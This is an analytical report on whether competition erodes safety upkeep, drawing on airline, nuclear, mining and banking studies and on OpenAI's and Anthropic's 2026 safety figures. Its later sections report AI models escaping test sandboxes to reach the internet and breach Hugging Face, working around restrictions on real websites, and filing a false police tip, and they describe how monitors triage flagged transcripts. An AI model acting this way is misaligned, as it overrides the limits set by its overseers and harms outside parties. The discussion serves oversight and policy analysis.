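Race games show how people respond to a rival, but they don't include safeguards that wear out. Airlines, power stations, mines and factories have depended on such safeguards for decades, and researchers can use their records to check whether companies under pressure neglect maintenance. Few companies track what they spend on safety, so researchers usually have to infer maintenance from accidents and injuries. Many of the studies also measure a shortage of money rather than competition, and a shortage can have other causes.

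### Airline profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not explain a low margin. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

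This estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when she compared each airline only with itself in other years, which helps account for the possibility that good managers might make some airlines both more profitable and safer than others.

The link between profit margins and safety seemed strongest among small airlines, and large ones showed no clear effect. Accidents were too rare to confirm the difference, averaging 1.3 a year per airline, so Nancy Rose also examined reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2–3% fewer at medium-sized ones, but slightly more at large ones. The main weakness of these figures is that airlines differ in how much they report, but if struggling airlines reported less, that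 would have made the link look weaker. Rose suggests that large airlines may show no clear effect because they have easier access to money, or because federal inspectors leave them less freedom to skimp on safety.

The US government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, which exposed airlines to much more competition. One researcher's data show no rise in accident risk afterwards. Poor finances could still make an individual airline less safe, even though competition had no visible effect on safety across the industry.

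Peter Madsen, a researcher at BYU, later analysed 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for each 10% that profits deviated from an airline's goal, in either direction. Managers close to a profit target may be the most tempted to economise, because a small saving can decide whether they reach it, although Madsen doubts that they consciously trade safety for profit. An AI developer close to meeting a promised release date could be similarly tempted to shorten its tests.

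Airlines also gain little by being safer than their rivals. The economist Savage concludes that market failures leave mainstream airlines with very similar levels of safety, and that these airlines rarely compete openly on safety.

### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, US utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies that sell electricity at market prices. Regulators continued to set prices for the rest. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared how safety changed in the two groups, so that nationwide trends cancelled out. At the sold reactors, fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell relative to the others. These events are rare, so the estimates are noisy. Davis and Wolfram found that the sales also raised generation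 by 10 percentage points.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market Deregulation and Nuclear Safety*, re-examined one of these measures, emergency shutdowns. The improvement was much smaller after they corrected several problems with the data and methods, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. Neither side found that competition made reactors more dangerous.

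Hausman suggests that competitive owners maintained their reactors well because outages cost them so much. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns an operating profit of $25 per megawatt-hour, or $600,000 a day. A 20-day shutdown would cost its owner $12 million. A $1 million repair that lowers the chance of such a shutdown by 10 percentage points is then worth $1.2 million to the owner, even if the owner does not care about the public. A utility has less reason to make the repair if its regulator lets it recover its costs from customers.

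This incentive protects the public only where the same upkeep prevents both outages and disasters. An owner could let equipment that matters only in a meltdown deteriorate for years without losing any sales, and the study's measures might not show it. Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe directly. She also notes that the law limits operators' liability for a catastrophic accident, that her explanation relies on a regulator able to shut unsafe plants, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

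Reactor owners also watch one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a non-profit body that the industry set up. Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, attribute part of the nuclear industry's success in managing risk to the institute, which monitors plants comprehensively and gives their owners strong incentives to reduce risk.

### Debt, cash and injured workers

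Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 25,380 US workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by an amount equal to 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year, and 6.5% more injuries that kept someone off work. These estimates compare each workplace with its own past, using only workplaces that appeared in the records more than once. Higher debt in later years didn't predict injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

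Companies with more debt may still differ in other ways, so they also studied three events that changed how much cash companies had:

- In 2004, a temporary tax cut let US companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008, the credit crisis hit companies whose debts happened to fall due at that time.
- During the 2000s, swings in the oil price changed how much money oil producers could spend on their other businesses.

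Each test compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The results imply that a typical increase in a company's cash flow would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil test is the weakest, with only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. The money was not assigned at random, so hidden differences between workplaces could explain part of any one result. To explain all three results, those differences would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated events.

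Neglecting safety seems to have hurt owners as well. A company with an injury rate one standard deviation higher had a market value 6.1% lower. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that managers short of cash may cut safety spending even when it would pay for itself, because the benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. They mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

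Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the 2003 study's sample was small, and that a company can make cuts that injure workers without breaking any rule that inspectors check. An AI developer could likewise pass every required test while cutting back on monitoring that no rule requires.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces become less safe after a company breaks the terms of a loan, because its creditors gain power over how it is run and press it to cut costs. This qualifies the earlier argument that lenders favour caution because they want the borrower to survive, since they may protect their loans by cutting maintenance that keeps other people safe.

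More money does not always improve safety, however. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used short-term changes in world metal prices to study US metal mines. Injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially when prices rose, but injuries fell when a change only gave a mine more cash.

Stopping production for maintenance costs more when the product's price is high. Suppose servicing a conveyor belt halts a mine for a day and prevents $80,000 of later losses. If a day's ore earns $50,000, the owner gains by servicing the belt. If the ore price rises and a day's ore earns $100,000, the owner gains by putting off the servicing, even though the mine can now afford it more easily. The toy model of repair gives the same result for an expanding market.

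### Banks with less to lose

A bank's licence is valuable if the law keeps rivals out, because the bank can then expect steady profits. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that growing competition had reduced the value of US bank licences, and that banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital to absorb losses. Deposit insurance encouraged this because every bank paid the same rate regardless of risk, and the insurer repaid depositors if the bank failed.

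Suppose a gamble gives a bank's shareholders an even chance of gaining $4 billion or losing the bank. If the bank's licence is worth $5 billion in future profits, the gamble loses them $500 million on average, and they should refuse it. If competition reduces the licence's value to $3 billion, the same gamble gains them $500 million on average. The bank's future profits play the same role here as future breeding seasons do in the theory of ageing.

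The 1988 version of Keeley's paper covers 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He measured the value of a bank's licence by the ratio of its assets' market value to their book value, and found that banks became riskier as this ratio fell. But bad loans can also lower a bank's market value and raise its risk, so competition need not be the cause of both.

Later research partly supports him. *Bank Risk Taking* reports that US banks with more market power over deposits take significantly less credit risk. But Havránek and Žigraiová combined 598 estimates from 31 studies in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* and found little overall connection between competition and stability. The estimates varied systematically with how researchers defined competition and stability and with the data and methods they used.

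Some of the variation reflects real differences between countries. *Bank competition and stability* finds that competition increases risk-taking more where deposit insurance is generous and where banks resemble one another. Investors don't reliably restrain banks. In a study of US banks in 2007 and 2013, Hughes, Mester and Moon (2016) found that the market rewarded some of the largest for taking risks.

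### Drift towards the safety boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society*, by the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), offers an explanation of how a company can come to neglect its protections without anyone deciding to, which accident statistics do not show. It treats an organisation's daily practice as a point moving within three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, staff have more work than they can accept if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third.

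Managers push for efficiency, which reduces the risk of bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways of working, which reduces the risk of overload. Everyone continually tries small variations and tends to keep those that save money or effort. These changes are small and sensible, but together they move working practices towards the limit of safe operation.

Nobody can see exactly where that boundary lies. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) explains that people work up to the boundary they perceive, which may be in the wrong place. After a shortcut has caused no trouble for a year, it starts to look like normal practice. A single safety campaign can counter the pressures toward the boundary only temporarily, because those pressures are constant.

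Rasmussen applied this to the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, in Belgium, in 1987. People in different parts of the operation had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each was trying to work more cheaply or quickly, and none could see how their decision combined with the others.

Several layers of protection can hide this kind of drift. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent safeguards fail together, and each fails 1% of the time. The chance of disaster is one in a million. If three teams each let their safeguard slip until it fails 10% of the time, the chance rises to one in a thousand. Each team sees a safeguard that fails ten times as often but still works 90% of the time, while the chance of disaster has grown a thousandfold. An AI developer could have this problem if separate teams run its misuse filters, monitoring and account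 checks.

Rasmussen based his account partly on court reports about Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, and blamed cost pressure in a competitive environment. Chernobyl fits this explanation poorly because the Soviet state ran the plant without commercial rivals, so pressure to produce evidently does not require a market. All four cases also ended in disaster. Organisations that drifted towards unsafe operation and then corrected themselves do not appear in such reports, and the model gives no estimate of how common they are.

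### The maintenance trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, asked why most companies get little from improvement methods that work very well in a few. They concluded that the choice of method matters much less than how the organisation responds to it. Output depends on how many hours people work and on how well their equipment and procedures function. Moving people from maintenance to production raises output immediately, but the equipment deteriorates gradually, so the loss comes later.

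Suppose a workshop has 100 staff hours a week. It spends 80 on production, making 80 units, and 20 on maintenance. Its manager then stops all maintenance. Output rises to 100 units a week, but the machines become 5% less productive each month. After six months, the manager can either keep skipping maintenance or spend 40 hours a week on it, which restores 5 percentage points of productivity a month.

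| Month | Maintenance continues | Maintenance stops | Maintenance stops, then catches up from month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | 80 | 77 | 77 |
| 7 | 80 | 74 | 44 |
| 9 | 80 | 66 | 50 |
| 12 | 80 | 57 | 59 |
| 13 | 80 | 54 | 80 |

A manager who judges each decision by the next quarter's figures will wrongly conclude that maintenance is harmful. Cutting maintenance immediately raises output by 25%, and weekly output doesn't fall below its old level until month 6. Restoring maintenance makes output drop sharply, and for five months the workshop produces less than it would have if it had kept neglecting its machines.

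People then tend to misread the cause. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning* describes companies that reward employees more for fixing crises than for preventing them, and managers who blame the wrong things when performance suffers. In the example, the manager might decide in month 6 that the staff have become lazy, and demand more production and even less maintenance.

The trap can occur without a competitor, but competition can make it harder to escape. The neglectful workshop's total output stays ahead of a careful rival's until month 11. If customers choose their supplier before then, the careful workshop may lose them even though its method is better. A rival is also a bigger problem during the catch-up period, because output in month 7 is barely half its normal level.

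The workshop at least gets a warning when its output falls. If skipped maintenance only raises the chance of a rare accident, output can stay at 100 until the accident happens. Repenning is still concerned with this problem, particularly in high-risk industries where feedback comes late, according to MIT Sloan's account of his 2025 book with Donald Kieffer.

### Why the results differ

Reactor owners lose revenue as soon as a reactor shuts down, so they have a commercial reason to maintain much of their equipment. AI developers have a similar reason to prevent service outages and fix faults that annoy customers. But a misuse filter can stop working without interrupting the model, as Anthropic's did for its contractors.

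Inspection probably explains some of the difference between large airlines, small airlines and ordinary workplaces. When a regulator finds hidden neglect, it can ground the aircraft or close the reactor, and the operator immediately loses money. Outside inspection of AI developers is much newer, and less thorough than inspection of reactors.

Researchers can also detect neglect more easily when its effects appear quickly. Cohn and Wardlaw found that debt affected injuries for at least two years, and managers who look can notice the effect in that time. Risky bank loans can seem profitable for much longer. Neglected AI upkeep can have either quick or delayed effects. Failure to retest a coding model may produce complaints within days, while a stolen model may cause harm only years later.

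Financial weakness matters most for companies with little cash and little future profit to protect, such as small airlines in a bad year or reactors near closure. A struggling AI developer may be in that position. The leading developers can usually raise money, so they more closely resemble the metal mines during a price boom. Extra funding should make upkeep easier to afford, but when the funding comes from surging demand, developers also forgo more revenue for each week they spend on upkeep.

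Insured banks could pass part of their losses on to others, and an AI developer could do the same if a catastrophe would cause far more harm than the developer could pay for. In this respect AI is closer to banking than to aviation, where even a very large crash harms a limited number of people and somebody can usually pay for the damage.

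## What AI developers spend on safety upkeep and what has changed it

AI developers have a much shorter track record than airlines and reactor owners, whose accident records span decades. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, both published figures in 2026 related to their spending on safety upkeep, and both disclosed incidents that exposed gaps in their protections. The figures measure different things, and none is an upkeep budget.

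### Six per cent of research computing power

In September 2026, Anthropic published three measurements and the methods behind them so other developers could use them. They cover the share of its AI research that AI carries out, how well the company oversees AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic chose to measure computing power partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July.

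Anthropic considers the 6% estimate conservative. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the estimate excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the separate computing power that runs safety classifiers. Safety research also tends to need less computing power than training an advanced model. For example, a researcher can spend a week reading transcripts on a laptop while a colleague's training run uses thousands of chips. Safety's share of staff time could therefore be well above 6%.

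The published 6% could overstate or understate upkeep. It includes research into new protections, which isn't upkeep, and leaves out the daily running of classifiers, which is. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computing power for research and 40% for serving customers. If safety takes the published 6% of the research part, it takes 3.6% of the total. If only a tenth of this safety research is upkeep, and classifiers take 1% of the power that serves customers, upkeep comes to about 0.8% of the total. If all of it is upkeep and classifiers take 10%, upkeep comes to 7.6%.

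A single week of data also can't show a trend. If safety research stayed at 6 units while a large training run raised total research from 100 units to 150, the safety share would drop to 4% without any cut in safety work. The week also ended a day before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, so the figure can't reflect reactions to that news.

### From a billion decisions to fifty transcripts

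Anthropic's oversight figures describe upkeep more directly. One system checks what an AI agent is about to do inside the company and can block it. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that this system had blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. That is at least 21,000 blocked actions in a month. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human reviewer.

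If each transcript took an hour to read, reading those 50 would take just over one person, while reading all 100,000 would take 2,500. Automation makes the monitoring affordable, but a person then sees an incident only if the software ranks it near the top. If 20 of a week's flagged transcripts contained something serious and the software put 90% of those 20 in the top 50, two a week would still go unread, or about 100 a year.

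A low blocking rate may also mean either that the agents rarely attempt anything dangerous or that the system often misses it when they do. A developer can find out which by planting known violations and counting how many its monitors catch. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the ways the company evaluates its monitors.

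Outsiders can't easily check any of these numbers, even when a developer invites them in. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks in 2026 (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers speed up. METR was studying the pace of Anthropic's research, not its safety budget, but a developer could have the same reason to withhold detailed figures on how it divides its staff and computing power. Competition may therefore make safety upkeep harder to observe, whether or not it also reduces that upkeep.

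### Two different figures of 20%

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference (running a model to produce output) that it covers. If the monitored inference made up 10% of a developer's computing power, monitoring would add 2% to the total. If it made up 40%, monitoring would add 8%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this, so the company has to supply the computing power itself.

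In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that it never received the promised amount and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024).

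Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the promised computing power would have become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If the total doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the total three years later. The team was also doing long-term research rather than maintaining existing protections. Still, the episode supports the premise that safety work and growth compete for one budget, and by Leike's account safety work was losing that competition within a year of a public commitment.

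| Figure | Share of what | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026: about 6% | Computing power for AI research and development | Safety classifiers, work that serves both safety and capability, staff time |
| OpenAI, August 2026: about 20% | Inference that the new monitoring covers | Other safety work, staff time, the cost of pausing research |
| OpenAI, 2023 pledge: 20% | Computing power secured by July 2023 | Everything the company acquired later |

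Nobody can rank the two companies from these figures. Anthropic accepts that comparisons between developers would need a common method and independent checks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never intended to release. Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) describes the breach as serious but says it had limited immediate consequences.

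OpenAI already had protections that might have prevented the incident. It applies several layers of safeguards when customers use its models, but it had not extended these to all of its internal tests. Part of this was deliberate, because the testers wanted to know what the models could do. But monitoring can alert staff without restricting the model. OpenAI used monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests.

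OpenAI later estimated that the August version of its monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. By August, the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so the July version might have done worse.

Staff also failed to act on early warnings. The first unintended internet access was on 26 May, and an internal team noticed unauthorised access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On 5 July, the security team dealt with an outage that the models had caused, but its leaders did not know about the most worrying behaviour, and the tests resumed. An alert led OpenAI to uncover what the models were doing 54 days after the first access.

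OpenAI says it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. That can be a sensible way to divide a limited budget, but in this case OpenAI misjudged the danger. The workers in Rasmussen's account make a similar mistake when they stay within the safety boundary as they perceive it. OpenAI does not mention competition in its explanation.

Leaving the tests unmonitored may have been against even OpenAI's own financial interest. In an example with invented numbers, the unmonitored tests use $50 million of computing power a year, so monitoring them would cost $10 million, and a two-week halt to training would cost $140 million. Monitoring would then pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a halt by just over seven percentage points. The company would have reason to pay for it even without caring about harm to outsiders, as long as it foresaw the danger.

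### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then let each kind of work resume once engineers had secured it. On 7 August, it gained a second reason for caution. An unreleased model called Astra had done so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability, as defined in its own safety framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

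On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company had also moved staff to security and alignment, and now required monitoring whenever its stronger models used tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Many Astra workloads were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety work first. It acknowledged great cost and delays to its research.

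OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It had not done so in May, when a team noticed unauthorised internet access. During the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

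By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models that involved tools. It trained models without live internet access, and its systems automatically paused the work if a model got online anyway. Staff could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. The company had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It did not claim that its test environments were impossible to breach. EconoTimes also reported that California was suing OpenAI, alleging at least 80 escapes from test environments.

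The 20% figure doesn't include the time lost to these pauses. They lasted two weeks and 11 days, about 7% of a year in total, although neither stopped all of the company's research.

### Anthropic from August to November

According to Constantin, Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, though it too had security incidents that summer. It may have been better prepared, since it had moved engineers to upkeep in the spring, but it also stood to gain ground while a rival paused. On 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

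In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

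One of these cases occurred in July, when a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the site's operators marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable. Anthropic had probably not found the tip when it said it saw no need to slow down.

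On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

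Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Outsiders can't easily verify this, and the announcement came less than eight weeks after the October disclosures. Several incidents together could have persuaded the company to wait even if no single one did.

### Neglect, repair and foresight

A developer that watches its systems closely should find faults soon after they appear, so long delays are one sign of neglect.

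| Problem | When it began | Time until the developer found it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological-weapons filters off for contractors | May 2025 | 11 months |
| Unauthorised access by a Claude model | January 2026 | About 7 months |
| Unintended internet access by OpenAI's models | May 2026 | 54 days, though a team saw early signs within days |
| False police tip from a Claude model | July 2026 | About 2 months |

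The delays may look shorter in recent years only because faults that take a long time to find are not yet in the table. If a fault that began in October 2026 takes a year to find, nobody can add it until late 2027, so recent entries have short delays whether or not monitoring has improved. A fairer measure would be the share of each year's faults that the developer found within, say, 60 days, calculated after enough time has passed to find the slow ones.

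These delays and what happened to the 2023 pledge are consistent with chronic neglect. OpenAI also had stronger protections on the models its customers used than on the ones in its internal tests, as one would expect if developers pay first for upkeep that customers notice. But the design of the tests explains part of that difference, and an honest mistake would look much the same to outsiders.

There is clearer evidence that competition has weakened AI developers' safety promises than that it has reduced their daily upkeep. Anthropic's policy was to stop building more capable models if it could not keep them safe. According to an item on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, the company loosened this pledge to compete with its peers. This doesn't show that Anthropic spent less on maintaining its protections.

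OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident is the clearest case of repair after damage. Within about a month of discovering the breach, the company had extended its monitoring, delayed training and reassigned staff. However, the restrictions on Astra followed a test result, not an accident. The September pause followed an alert about limited internet access, a kind of warning that had not stopped the tests before July. The incident seems to have made OpenAI quicker to act on early warnings.

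Anthropic's transfer of engineers in the spring and its delay in November are the best candidates for cases where a developer increased upkeep before harm occurred. Both slowed Anthropic's growth while rivals were free to continue, but the delay came only after the company had disclosed a series of incidents that served as warning signs. Both therefore fit the weaker claim that competition delays upkeep until the need is obvious. Anthropic also had the money to wait in November, having just raised about $81 billion in its first public sale of shares, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

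All of these increases came from executives changing their minds, often within weeks. In the Price equation, they belong in the policy term, not in the term for selection among companies.

Another year or two of data would help show whether the increases were a repair or a lasting change. If they were only a reaction to bad news, monitoring should cover less of the work and test environments should become less strict as people forget the incidents of 2026. By November, OpenAI's monitoring rules had been in place for three months and had become broader. Anthropic has said it hopes to keep publishing its measurements. If it repeats the July measurement during a period without incidents, using the same definitions, readers could see whether safety's share of research computing power has fallen.

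## Rules and conditions that raise spending on upkeep

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic chose to expand upkeep in 2026, and they can reverse that choice just as quickly. Some proposals for making the change last would reduce the reward for growth or make neglect more expensive for the developer. Others would postpone the date on which success is judged, protect developers from outside danger, or make upkeep cheaper. Most supporters of these proposals have safety research or the pace of development in mind rather than upkeep, so the evidence that the proposals would help upkeep is often indirect.

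### Minimum shares and common limits

A government could require every developer to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety research. In Gan's race model, three developers that each devote 5% face a 75% probability of catastrophe. A 10% minimum lowers that probability to 67.5%, and a 25% minimum lowers it to 53.6%.

The improvement is limited because lower danger makes speed more attractive. With the 25% minimum, developers raise the share they put into capability research from 50% to 75%. If they had kept their old pace, the model would give a probability of about 46%. The model probably exaggerates this reaction because it leaves no computing power for customers, whose payments real developers need.

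Limiting capability research works better in the model, provided that the limit binds everyone:

| Limit on capability research | Probability of catastrophe if one developer accepts it | If all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of computing power | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

When a limit cuts one developer's capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The industry-wide reduction in danger is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three developers.

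*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests combining two minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Gan did not model this combination, but Gan's formulas give a probability of catastrophe of about 12%. Developers would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide which research counts as safety, and a developer that used the share for capability research would be giving its findings to rivals.

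A minimum for safety research might not improve upkeep, because a developer could meet it entirely with new research and leave its old filters unchecked. The 70% minimum for customers could even increase the need for upkeep, because more use means more traffic to monitor. A rule meant to protect upkeep would have to specify the work, for example by requiring developers to repeat certain tests within 30 days of any change to a model.

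### Who gives up the computing power

Extra safety work has to take computing power from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking that power from customers with taking it from capability research. The model has a single developer and a regulator that sets how all the computing power is divided, so the developer can't respond to lower danger by speeding up.

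If customers give up enough computing power to raise the safety share from 5% to a constant 14.8%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. It falls to 51% if customers lose the same total amount of service but the developer does more of the safety research early. In that case, the safety share starts at more than a third and drops back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its final level. Over the whole period, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of average service. If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25%, this early schedule lowers it to 14%.

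Early research helps more because it reduces all the danger still to come. It also takes less away from customers, since the developer has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage.

Whether capability research should also give up computing power for safety depends on whether that computing power can serve customers once the research is finished. If it can, delaying the research deprives customers of a large improvement in service, and it is better to take the computing power for safety from their current share. If it can't, delay does them little harm and research should contribute. Research also becomes the better source when it uses more than about 64% of computing power, because trimming a large share slows progress less. Gan cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to things other than serving paying customers.

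The advice to act early suits research whose results keep their value, but not upkeep, because a filter that engineers retrained in the first month may not stop an attack in the fifteenth month. In Gan's schedule, the safety share is back at 5% for roughly the last three months, when the models are most capable and most of the danger occurs. A developer that applied this schedule to monitoring and retesting would cut both during that period.

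### Publishing capability research

Developers in Gan's race model would also slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a developer win the commercial prize. Each developer's research would advance everyone's models, changing the shared danger and everyone's arrival date in the same proportion. Each developer would then face the same trade-off between danger and delay as under a common rule, and together they would slow to the pace that rule would set.

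Gan gives three reasons why publication would achieve less in practice. A developer that publishes late keeps a head start until it publishes. A developer that keeps some research secret has a reason to race again. Foreign rivals can also read the findings, which the model leaves out. Publishing the AI models as well as the findings would also make upkeep harder, since a developer can't monitor or repair copies that run on other people's computers.

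### Pledges and short delays

President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. Each company agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls that monitor its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The commitments are voluntary, though the CBS News headline *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes a stronger description. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

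The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027, and to aim for a first board review by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

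The accord does not limit speed, so in Gan's model it does not change the race. It could increase upkeep, because auditors would check that existing controls still work. However, it has no penalties and does not require companies to publish what the auditors find, so a company could hire an auditor on time and then ignore the results.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining directly reduces speed, but only slightly, because the rest of its research continues. The median estimate is that it delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers this estimate a little too low.

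Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the takeoff period, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, regards 14 days as hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop.

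These estimates measure how much later new capabilities arrive, but a pause that barely delays them can still be useful for upkeep. Anthropic's month-long freeze on its training environments gave it time to rebuild its checks, and six weeks would allow a good deal of similar work if the company assigned people to it.

Voluntary steps achieve more if rivals copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, neglecting such practices makes hiring harder. But this is an interested party's recollection, and job candidates can reward only practices they have heard about.

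### Inspectors inside the company

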